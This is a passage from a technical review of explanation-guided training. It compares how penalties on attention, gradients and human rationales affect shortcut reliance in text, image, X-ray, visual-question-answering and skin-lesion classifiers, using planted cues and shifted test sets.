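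The bias against identity terms came from the comments themselves and was not planted. But Liu and Avci tested behaviour in much the same way, by putting different identity terms into templates such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …". Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144.

Over the whole template set, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.885 to 0.952. Liu and Avci also summed the gaps between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, and this total fell from 2.77 to 0.01. They chose $\lambda$ by performance on ordinary comments, so they did not need unbiased data to tune the penalty.

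They also tried a simpler remedy, replacing every identity term with one special token. This made the network treat all the terms alike, but its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on ordinary comments fell from 0.728 to 0.607. With the penalty instead, the score rose to 0.752. Liu and Avci suggest that the replacement removes useful information, whereas the penalty discourages the network from using it.

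The penalty seems to have changed the embeddings too. In the ordinary network, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were mostly insults. After training with the penalty, its nearest neighbour was the token used to pad short comments, so the network may have been treating the word almost as a blank. Liu and Avci acknowledge that this becomes a problem when someone uses an identity term as an insult. The word is then part of the evidence, and a list of forbidden words cannot distinguish that use from a neutral one.

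Marking toxic words helped mainly when data were scarce. With 1 or 5 per cent of the training comments, the guided network was clearly more accurate than the ordinary one, but the advantage shrank as Liu and Avci added more comments. One per cent is about 957 comments, of which perhaps 93 are toxic, so the list of toxic words supplied much of what the network could not learn from so few examples. At these sizes, labelling every comment that contained a listed word as toxic did better than either network.

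A target of 1 is also hard to justify for every word. Integrated gradients must add up to the difference between the network's output for a comment and its output for a neutral baseline, which is at most 1 here. If a comment contains two listed words, both can reach their target only if the attributions of the other words total about −1 or lower. The target also applies to harmless comments that contain a listed word. A target of zero doesn't have these problems.

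The two kinds of guidance overlook different things. Return to the review above, and suppose that an attention map always adds up to 1. In the table, the forbidden-word penalty is the square of the attention on "video", and the right-evidence penalty is the average absolute difference from a target that puts all the attention on "clumsy":

| "A" | "clumsy" | "video" | "film" | Forbidden-word penalty | Right-evidence penalty |
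|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The forbidden-word penalty does not apply to the second map, even if "film" is another misleading cue. The right-evidence penalty does, so it can act on cues nobody has noticed. But it penalizes attention on a harmless word as much as attention on the planted cue. It also requires a complete rationale, because it penalizes attention on any useful word the annotator missed.

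### A planted comma

Attention and gradients describe a network that processes the whole text. In selective rationalisation, by contrast, one network, the selector, picks a few words, and a second, the predictor, receives only those. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, planted punctuation in beer reviews to test whether selectors would pick it. In the training and validation sets, they put a comma at the start of 80 per cent of the positive reviews and 20 per cent of the negative ones. The remaining reviews got a full stop instead. The test reviews were unchanged.

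None of the methods they compared trains on human rationales. Their own method, causal rationalisation, gives each selected word a score equal to the fall in the probability of the correct label when the predictor no longer sees that word. Training favours selections with high scores. The table shows how often four of the methods selected the planted mark, and their test accuracy after training without and with planted punctuation, in per cent:

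| Method | Aroma: mark selected | Aroma: accuracy | Palate: mark selected | Palate: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selector and predictor (2016) | 97.4 | 82.4 → 79.0 | 55.7 | 74.0 → 72.0 |
| Information bottleneck, which limits how much is selected | 97.6 | 83.5 → 80.2 | 23.2 | 74.3 → 75.2 |
| Invariant rationalisation, which compares several training environments | 40.3 | 84.3 → 84.0 | 7.2 | 76.8 → 76.5 |
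| Causal rationalisation | 37.9 | 86.6 → 85.0 | 3.0 | 75.7 → 73.0 |

Causal rationalisation selected the planted mark least often, but it also lost the most accuracy on palate. With 200 test reviews, each review changes accuracy by half a percentage point, and several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Even the methods that selected the mark in almost every aroma review lost only about three points of accuracy.

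This is partly because the mark takes up only one of the roughly nine words the predictor receives. The reviews have about 90 words, and Zhang and colleagues highlight 10 per cent of them, which leaves about eight other words. The unchanged test reviews also contain no planted mark to mislead the predictor. A test with the comma and full stop swapped would have shown how strongly the predictor relied on the marks.

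The causal score may have worked because the cue was unreliable. Suppose the comma alone makes a positive label 80 per cent likely, the word "fragrant" alone makes it 99 per cent likely, and the two are independent once the label is known. Together they make it 99.7 per cent likely. Removing "fragrant" lowers the probability by about 20 points and removing the comma lowers it by less than one, so "fragrant" gets the higher score. If the comma always matched the label, it would make the probability 100 per cent on its own, and removing "fragrant" would make no difference. The comma would then get the higher score, because the score measures what the predictor uses, even if that is a shortcut.

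Zhang and colleagues also report a case where explanations improved while predictions got worse. They took another method, folded rationalisation, in which the selector and predictor share an encoder, and retrained it with a lower learning rate on the aroma reviews with planted punctuation. Its agreement with human annotations rose from an F1 score of 27.0 to 42.7, but its accuracy fell from 84.5 to 65.3 per cent.

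### Human rationales on ordinary reviews

Researchers who train text classifiers with human rationales usually train on one dataset and test on others, without planting a cue. They hope that a model which relies on the right words will handle unfamiliar text better. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes three such tests: new datasets for the same task, contrast sets, and short artificial sentences that each test one ability, such as handling negation. To make a contrast set, people edit real examples slightly so that the correct answer changes. A model passes only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right.

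Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on SST sentences with human rationales. Accuracy on SST itself was about 94 per cent with or without guidance from the rationales. However, a penalty on last-layer attention raised accuracy from 89.8 to 96.2 per cent on long film reviews and from 92.1 to 94.8 per cent on Yelp reviews. The pass rate on a contrast set of film reviews rose from 73.9 to 81.3 per cent. Of these tests, the contrast set is the closest to a planted-cue test, because its edits change the meaning and leave most other words in place.

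Gains on one test did not guarantee gains on another. In a second task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Guidance on gradient times input gave the best F1 score on a new dataset, 55.3 per cent compared with 46.2 per cent without guidance, but the model trained this way passed only 16.2 per cent of a contrast set, compared with 16.8 per cent without guidance.

The choice of explanation mattered a great deal too. Joshi and colleagues also trained a separate explainer to produce rationales, but did not train it to be faithful to the classifier. In its worst setting, accuracy on long film reviews fell to 74.7 per cent and the pass rate on the film contrast set fell to 29.3 per cent. They suspect that the explainer's lack of faithfulness caused these drops.

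Joshi and colleagues also replaced individual rationales with a general list of sentiment words, marking every occurrence as relevant. When guidance was applied to gradient-times-input explanations, accuracy on long film reviews was similar, at 95.8 per cent with the list and 95.5 per cent with individual rationales. On the artificial sentences, though, only one of the settings with the list had a lower average failure rate than the unguided model.

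### Which attributions changed

The usual explanation for these gains is that guided models rely more on the words people marked. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) by comparing the attribution method used in training with others that were not. They also trained BigBird on SST and repeated each setting with 15 random seeds, where Joshi and colleagues had used three.

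They guided three attributions: last-layer attention, gradient times input, and attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers. Rollout assumes that at each layer, half of a position's information comes from itself and half from the positions it attends to. In the example with "video", suppose the position that the classifier reads attends only to itself in the first layer and only to "clumsy" in the last. Rollout then gives 0.25 to "clumsy" and 0.25 to "video", so it includes the cue that last-layer attention misses.

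Ferreira and colleagues checked the results with methods such as DecompX, which splits each word's internal representation into contributions from the input words and follows those contributions through the whole network. They tested the methods on the unguided model by measuring how its predictions changed when the highest-scoring words were kept or removed, and DecompX was among the most faithful.

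They trained with the guidance in two ways. Joint training is the usual method, with a penalty weight between 0.6 and 1.4. Constrained training instead requires the penalty to stay below a bound $b$:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{exp}}(\theta) \leq b$$

They set $b$ close to the lowest value the model reached when trained on the explanation penalty alone. The model therefore has to match the rationales closely, even if its predictions get worse.

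The first three columns of figures below show agreement with human rationales on SST, measured as the chance that an attribution ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so 50 is what random scores would give. The last three show F1 scores for the predictions. All are in per cent:

| Guidance | Last-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
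| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Gradient times input, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Gradient times input, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

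Joint guidance of attention brought the attention map much closer to the human rationales, but left rollout and DecompX almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues examined the layers separately and found that only the last one had moved closer to the rationales. The earlier layers could still mix in information from unmarked words, as in the example with "video". But another method that covers all layers showed a modest rise, from 59.0 to 64.5, so the guidance may have had a small effect on earlier layers too.

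With rollout and gradient times input, joint training barely brought even the guided attribution closer to the rationales. These attributions depend on every layer, so matching the rationales restricts much more of the model's computation. When Ferreira and colleagues raised the penalty weight far enough, the model's attributions matched the rationales, but its classification loss increased. Constrained training on rollout brought all the attributions closer to the rationales, but F1 scores fell on SST and on every new dataset.

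The improvement on new data therefore does not seem to come from greater reliance on the marked words. Joint attention guidance barely changed DecompX but gave the highest scores in the table on long film reviews and Yelp. Rollout with the constraint changed DecompX most and lowered the scores. Even with attention guidance, forcing closer agreement with the rationales removed the gain on long film reviews. Agreement with the rationales also did not predict performance on new data among models that differed only in their seed.

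Much of the average gain came from fewer bad runs. Ferreira and colleagues found that unguided training sometimes produced a model that did poorly on new data, and that guidance made this less common. On long film reviews, joint attention guidance gave a gain of 2.1 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, so the gain could still be partly chance. Joshi and colleagues had reported a gain of 6.3 points with the same kind of guidance, but they averaged three runs rather than 15, so a single bad run would have much more influence on their result. On Yelp, the gain in the 15-run experiment was smaller but clearer, at 0.7 points or about 2.4 standard errors.

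These results do not rule out that moderate reliance on the marked words helps. The constraint is severe, and Ferreira and colleagues derived the SST rationales with a heuristic that may have left out useful words. Guidance might also help just by regularising the model. Training with randomly chosen words instead of the rationales would test this, as the useless mask did on Decoy MNIST. Because nobody had planted a cue, the evidence about reliance comes from attributions. Ferreira and colleagues checked how faithful these were to the unguided model, but the attributions may be less faithful to a guided one.

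### Planted words and human rationales together

Planting a word in the text would let researchers check directly whether a model relies on it. Tests that combine planted words with training on human rationales appear to be rare for transformers, and even rarer for large language models. Two 2025 experiments with film reviews come close, but Ghitu and colleagues marked the planted words as forbidden instead of marking the right evidence, and Eshuijs and colleagues did not train on rationales.

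The experiment by Ferreira and colleagues would need only a small change to include a planted shortcut. Researchers could add one word to the positive SST sentences and another to the negative ones, keep the existing rationales, and swap the two words at test time. If a model guided on last-layer attention still changed its answers with the planted word, while its attention map stayed on the words marked in the rationales, the guidance would have changed the explanation without stopping the model from using the shortcut. The same test on a model guided with rollout would show whether an attribution that covers every layer prevents this, and how much it reduces accuracy.

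## Explanation change and behaviour change compared

Dembinsky and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on images, using the planted cues in their cFMNIST dataset. They gave every guided network the same masks of the clothing. In some runs they used the masks to alter the training images, and in others they used them as a target for the network's attributions. They measured predictions and explanations separately, so we can check whether the two changed together.

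### Four uses of the same mask

Each objective adds one term, weighted by $\lambda$, to the classification loss $\ell$. In the table, $f$ is the network, $y$ is the label, $\xi$ is the attribution map for the correct class, and the mask $\tilde{E}$ is 1 on the clothing and 0 elsewhere.

| Objective | Added term | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\ell(f(x_e), y)$ | The right answer for $x_e$, a picture of the clothing alone on an average background |
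| Uncertainty | $\text{KL}(f(x_u), \text{uniform})$ | Equal probabilities for all ten types of clothing in $x_u$, where a circle hides the clothing |
| Invariance | $\lVert \xi \odot (1-\tilde{E}) \rVert_1$ | No attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | $1 - \cos(\xi, \tilde{E})$ | An attribution map with the same shape as the mask |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty are forms of rationale-based augmentation, since they train the network on altered pictures. Invariance and Alignment act on the attribution map. To make this map, Dembinsky and colleagues add up the absolute input gradients over the colour channels at each pixel, then scale the map so that it sums to 1.

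Because of this scaling, the Invariance loss is the share of attribution outside the clothing, and it has the same weakness as the penalty for graph networks described earlier. Suppose the gradients on a planted patch and on a shoe each add up to 1, so the loss is 0.5. If the network becomes nine times as sensitive to the shoe, the loss falls to 0.1, even though its sensitivity to the patch has not changed.

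Alignment is stricter about the shape of the map. Divide a picture into four equal parts, with a shoe in the first two and the patch in the third:

| Attribution on the four parts | Invariance loss | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The third map has 40 per cent of its attribution on the patch, yet its Alignment loss is slightly lower than that of the second map, which highlights only half of the shoe. If half of the shoe is enough to recognise it, Alignment penalises a network for using a good rule.

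Sufficiency does not use attributions, but a network can satisfy it without dropping the shortcut. The original pictures stay in the training data, so a network that follows the patch when there is one and otherwise looks at the clothing does well on both kinds of picture. It is penalised only on original pictures with a mismatched patch, which are about 5 per cent of the total when the cue strength $p$ is 0.95. Replacing the patch with a random one would stop this strategy from working.

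Dembinsky and colleagues also tested all four terms together, a combination they call VisFIS\*. They used two kinds of network. ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, started from random weights, while ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained five networks for each weight $\lambda$ and ten for the unguided baseline, and they report medians.

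### Accuracy and reliance

The first two of the four measures concern behaviour. Robustness is accuracy on the randomised-cue test, and reliance is the difference between accuracy on the object alone and on the cue alone. Augmentation raised robustness by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for the objectives that act on attributions.

The results behind these averages differed greatly between cues. Sufficiency helped most with the patch and with strongly correlated backgrounds. In these settings it also tended to raise accuracy on the clothing alone and make the cue alone less useful to the network, so the better test results accompanied a shift in what the network used. No objective made a noteworthy difference on the clean dataset. This is some evidence that the gains came from correcting the shortcut, because a general benefit from extra training pictures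 should have appeared on that dataset too.

Sufficiency was weaker and less regular with the colour cast. A cut-out shoe keeps its tint, and when $p$ is 0.95 the tint matches the label in 95 per cent of the cut-outs, so a model can learn the same shortcut from the altered pictures as from the originals. Invariance and Alignment did comparatively better, though their gains were still small. They have no obvious way to remove a tint that covers the clothing, because attribution to the clothing counts as correct under the mask.

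The Uncertainty objective rarely improved accuracy. VisFIS\* helped with some patch datasets and often made the networks much worse at using the cue alone. But it did not reliably keep the gains of its best component, and it lost a comparatively large amount of accuracy on pictures where the cue still predicts the label. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect the objectives interfere with one another. But they gave each term the weight that had worked best alone and did not search for a good combination, so their results may understate what VisFIS\* can do.

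The transformer led to the same general conclusions, but its unguided accuracy was higher, so it had less room to improve. The rule for stopping training may favour the guided networks. Dembinsky and colleagues used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training an unguided network, but for guided networks they used the full loss, including the added term. A network trained with Sufficiency was therefore selected partly for recognising clothing on a plain background, which may account for some of its advantage.

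### Attribution on the clothing

The third measure is plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues mainly use Importance Mass, the share of absolute attribution that lies inside the clothing mask. Invariance and Alignment improved it most clearly, by up to 14 points on average. On input-gradient maps, Importance Mass is 1 minus the Invariance loss, apart from small differences such as the choice of class. A rise on these maps therefore mostly shows that training met its objective.

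Maps not used in training give a better check. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients improved much as plain gradients did, which is expected because they average the same gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the picture, improved less, and less consistently. Occlusion covers one square at a time and records how much the score for the predicted class changes. SHAP works much like LIME, but its weights are based on a rule for sharing credit among the regions.

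These methods measure how the network's output changes when parts of the image are removed. Their results improved less, which fits the small gains in accuracy and suggests that Invariance and Alignment changed the gradients more than the network's dependence on the cue. The comparison is inexact because the three methods score whole squares or regions, which can extend beyond the edge of the clothing.

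Sufficiency, the most successful objective on the behavioural measures, raised Importance Mass only modestly. Plausibility, unlike accuracy, did not vary with the type or strength of the cue. Anyone who ranked the objectives by their heat maps would have chosen Invariance or Alignment, even for the patch, where Sufficiency did more to correct the network. Other research has likewise found that a model can still use a feature that its explanations no longer show.

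### Better behaviour with lower measured faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues replace parts of a picture with an average value, step by step. They do this once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order, and check after each step whether the network still gives its original answer. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the answer survives step $k$ in the first order and 0 if it does not, and let $b_k$ be the same for the second order. The score $S$ over $n$ steps is a weighted sum of the differences:

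$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(b_k - a_k), \qquad w_k = \left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^3$$

With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. Suppose that removing the pixels with the lowest attributions first changes the answer only at the last step. If removing the pixels with the highest attributions first changes the answer at the first step, the score is 1.55. If that change comes one step later, the score drops to 0.55. The early steps have the most weight, so a map scores well when it gives the highest attributions to the pixels that the answer depends on.

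If the network relies on the planted patch, a map that highlights the patch scores highly, so a high score does not rule out a shortcut.

With the strongest background cue, by contrast, Sufficiency improved ResNet18's accuracy on random cues and its preference for the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. With the strongest patch, VisFIS\* improved robustness, reliance and plausibility, but the faithfulness score again fell across the methods. Dembinsky and colleagues infer that training shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour, so the new maps missed some of the remaining dependence on the patch.

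This explanation is plausible for VisFIS\*, which contains two objectives that act on the map, but less convincing for Sufficiency, which does not act on the map. Alternatively, the networks' answers may have become harder to change by removing pixels. A small patch disappears in the first step or two, and an answer based on it may change at once. A coat covers many more pixels, and a network may still recognise it after losing the most important 5 per cent, even if the map ranks every pixel correctly. In that case the score would fall because the evidence had become more spread out. Comparing faithfulness scores before and after guidance mixes these effects, because it compares two different networks as well as two sets of maps.

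The results cover more types of cue than earlier tests did, but all the pictures are synthetic and come from one clothing task. Dembinsky and colleagues also guided the networks with only one attribution method, the input gradient, and another might have changed behaviour more. They did not train with deliberately wrong masks, which they suggest as future work.

### X-ray networks with better and worse maps

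Viviano and colleagues had already found a loose connection between maps and behaviour in work on chest X-rays. They used real images but controlled the misleading correlation. For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, they took 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training data from one collection of X-rays and 10 per cent from another, then reversed the shares for the test. For a second task, detecting pneumonia, they did the same with the direction the X-rays passed through the body.

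The masks marked the diseased regions for pneumonia, but for the heart task they only excluded the edges of the image. Viviano and colleagues compared the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues with GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. They also tried ActDiff, which acts on the network's internal activity instead of its explanation. The network processes the full image and a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and ActDiff penalises any difference between the two internal representations.

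The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the largest input gradients:

| Training | Heart: ROC area | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: ROC area | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
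| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff improved the predictions most, but its maps overlapped slightly less with the diseased regions than the unguided network's maps did. GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than chance. Its prediction score rose from 0.20 to 0.49, possibly only because the network stopped following the direction of the X-ray, without learning to recognise the disease. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the predictions, while training on shuffled copies gave the best average predictions without improving the maps. That average is uncertain because its standard deviation over ten runs was 0.09.

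In the synthetic cross-counting task, networks with better maps tended to generalise better, although the network trained on shuffled copies was an exception. The type of cue may explain why this pattern disappeared in the X-rays. The planted box sat in a corner, outside the mask, whereas images from different hospitals may differ in contrast or sharpness across the whole image. A network could then look only at the lungs and still recognise the hospital. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot be expected to remove misleading signals inside the mask.

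Guidance could also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to correct. On versions of the data without the misleading correlation, ActDiff lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia task. GradMask caused almost no loss on either task.

### Gains with the wrong marks

A successful result does not by itself show that the network learned from the marks. The extra loss could help by disturbing training in some general way, as results with useless masks on Decoy MNIST suggested for CDEP. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined this possibility in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, which covers visual question answering, where a network answers questions about pictures.

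The shortcut in this task is usually in the question. If the answer to most training questions that begin "What sport" is "tennis", a network can do well without using the picture. The test collection VQA-CP makes such shortcuts fail by changing which answers are common for each type of question, without planting a cue.

Shrestha and colleagues tested two methods that train a network to be sensitive to the parts of the picture people marked as important. HINT matches the order of importance that people gave to the regions. SCR penalises the network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the most important region supports a wrong answer more strongly. They trained both methods with human marks, with the same marks reversed, and with random ones. Accuracy in per cent was:

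| Marks | HINT, answers shifted | SCR, answers shifted | HINT, ordinary test | SCR, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Human, reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Training with human marks raised scores on the shifted test by 8 to 9 points, but so did training with every kind of wrong mark. The differences between them were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the network unlearn which answers usually go with a question.

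They also produced the gain without marks. Their alternative adds a second loss that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, whatever the picture shows. With equal weight on both losses, the best score $p$ for an answer whose target is $t$ satisfies

$$\frac{t}{p} = \frac{2-t}{1-p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{t}{2}.$$

A correct answer should therefore score 0.5 instead of 1. This loss, applied to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data, raised accuracy on the shifted test to 48.9 per cent, about as much as the human marks had.

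Shrestha and colleagues add that the methods lowered accuracy on the training data, which they would not expect of a network that had learned to use the picture. This argument is weaker because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, a network that stops using a shortcut can lose accuracy wherever the shortcut still works. If the networks did learn from the content of the marks, the results with wrong marks are much harder to explain than the drop in accuracy.

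Networks trained with the human marks were better than the others at locating the relevant regions, though still poor. Only 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers, and 20 per cent of SCR's, relied most on one of the three regions that people considered most relevant. Despite their better explanations, these networks were no more accurate than those trained with random marks.

### A method that needs the right marks

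Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that does depend on the marks. It combines the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested separately. The networks receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, so hiding part of a picture means replacing the numbers that describe an object. Ying and colleagues used three question-answering datasets: CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and GQA and VQA-HAT, which have photographs. Accuracy after a shift in the common answers, in per cent, was:

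| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden, no marks | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS helped on all three datasets when the marks were correct, but did worse than no guidance when they were random. It also improved accuracy without a shift, from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent on CLEVR-XAI. HINT brought little or no improvement, which agrees with Shrestha and colleagues' doubts about that method.

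Random marks are a demanding control because they can themselves do damage. Training for sufficiency with random marks may require the network to answer a question about an object that has been removed. Comparing against randomly hidden objects avoids most of this problem because the selection changes throughout training. On CLEVR-XAI, random hiding alone gained 2.3 points, about a third of the 7 points that VisFIS gained. The remaining two thirds of the gain are better evidence that the marks mattered.

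An appendix to *VisFIS* describes a test in which one objective at a time received random marks while the others kept the correct ones. Accuracy fell most when Sufficiency had the random marks, fell less for Uncertainty and Alignment, and did not fall for Invariance. Any contribution Invariance made to the combination apparently did not depend on marking the right objects.

The objective that works best alone differs between the two studies. On CLEVR-XAI, Alignment raised accuracy after the shift by 4.8 points, Sufficiency by 4.1, Invariance by 2.1 and Uncertainty by 1.5. On cFMNIST, Alignment did much less than Sufficiency. One likely reason is that the CLEVR-XAI shortcut is in the question, so a network that attends more to the relevant objects has an alternative to guessing from the words. In cFMNIST, both the cue and the clothing are in the picture, and a network can become more sensitive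 to the clothing while still using the cue. Ying and colleagues also used expected gradients for Alignment on cFMNIST, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues used plain gradients.

### Plausibility and correct answers

Ying and colleagues then asked when a plausible explanation indicates a correct answer. Across their networks, average plausibility and accuracy correlated at only 0.14, which was not clearly different from zero. The full VisFIS network had the highest accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, but its explanations agreed less with the marks than the unguided network's did (rank correlations of 0.23 and 0.29).

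The pattern was clearer in individual predictions, about 4 million in all, grouped by the faithfulness of their explanations. Faithfulness was measured by keeping or removing the objects with the highest attributions and recording the change in the network's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the network was correct about 90 per cent of the time when the explanation was most plausible and about 12.5 per cent of the time when it was least plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

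This is to be expected when a planted cue's link to the label is broken. If a faithful map highlights the cue, the network is using it and will often be wrong. An unfaithful map can highlight the clothing while the answer still comes from the cue. But the relationship is a correlation between predictions, and Ying and colleagues do not claim that it is causal. A clear picture with an easy question could produce both a correct answer and a sensible explanation.

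It also does not follow that training should raise plausibility. Training a network until its explanations look plausible can make them less faithful, unlike selecting predictions whose explanations are already plausible and faithful. The VisFIS\* network with the strongest patch may be an example, since its maps moved towards the clothing while their measured faithfulness fell.

Ying and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy after the shift from measurements made before it. Ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy after the shift. They also measured whether a network was right for the right reasons. The best of these measures, accuracy on the marked objects alone, correlated at only 0.33, and adding them to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. This probably does not extend to a strong planted cue. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues' unguided network was more accurate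 than the guided one while the grey squares were intact, but less accurate once they were random.

### Marks and tests that miss their target

Inaccurate marks could explain part of the disagreement over visual question answering. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30 per cent of their GQA training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them, because the object detector had missed or misnamed something. The usual way of matching marks to objects by position also selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, only 2.6 of which were relevant.

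They added the missing information to the training data and marked only objects that matched in both position and content. The gain from VisFIS on the shifted test rose from 0.9 to 3.3 points. Most of this increase came from the added information, since the gain was 2.5 points with the same information but marks based on position alone. The corrected marks mattered more on questions with complete visual information at test time, where they raised accuracy from 66.4 to 68.8 per cent. The corrections had no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where the annotations are much sparser.

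The shifted tests are also less strict than tests with a planted cue. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) checked whether correct answers depended on the relevant objects. On a shifted version of GQA, one standard network answered 44.6 per cent of the questions correctly, but about two thirds of those answers did not depend properly on the right part of the picture. A network can therefore improve on such a test by guessing better, whereas on a randomised-cue test of cFMNIST it must recognise the clothing to beat chance.

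## Whether the results carry over to shortcuts found in real data

Experimenters who plant a cue have an exact mask and a test set without the correlation, and they know they have not added a second cue. In real data, the masks usually come from people or software and contain errors, the test images usually have the same correlation as the training images, and another cue may remain unnoticed.

### Coloured patches on skin lesions

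Researchers have tried the penalties described earlier on ISIC, the collection of skin-lesion photographs, more often than on any other real dataset. The version that Rieger and colleagues prepared has 19,372 images of non-cancerous lesions and 2,282 of cancerous ones. The coloured patches appear on about half of the non-cancerous images and none of the cancerous ones. Software made the masks by dividing each image into regions of similar colour and marking those that differed strongly from light skin.

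Rieger and colleagues used VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layers. They measured the area under the ROC curve:

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The network in the second row is a useful control because it never saw a patch in training, so it cannot have learned to use patches as a shortcut. It scored only 0.01 higher than the ordinary network on patch-free images, so by this measure the shortcut did almost no harm. CDEP scored slightly higher than the control, which suggests that some of its small gain came from something other than dropping the shortcut, perhaps from the extra non-cancerous images.

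The low score for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it. The penalty needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train with 16 images at a time and a very low learning rate, and they could not try many settings. Only 10.5 per cent of the images are cancerous, so about one in six random batches would contain no cancerous image.

The area under the curve also misses one effect of the shortcut, because it depends only on how the network ranks the images. Suppose a network treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer, and gives every patch-free non-cancerous lesion a 60 per cent probability of cancer and every cancerous lesion 80 per cent. The ranking is perfect, so the area under the curve is 1, but with a cut-off of 50 per cent the network classifies all of these lesions as cancerous.

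Heo and colleagues measured accuracy by group, which does depend on the cut-off. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch, three times for each method. The table gives their results in per cent, with the mean of the two patch-free groups added:

| Training | Non-cancerous, no patch | Cancerous | Mean of the two | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 55.9 |
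| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 60.9 |
| Worst-case search | 65.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 67.5 |

The worst-group figure can be lower than both group figures because Heo and colleagues took the worst group in each run before averaging.

With guidance, the networks classified more patch-free lesions as non-cancerous. A network that stopped treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer would do the same. But the mean of the two groups barely changed, and its largest gain, 2.2 points, is small compared with the variation between runs. Guidance therefore seems to have moved the cut-off without making the networks much better at telling the lesions apart. This agrees with the control in Rieger and colleagues' experiment.

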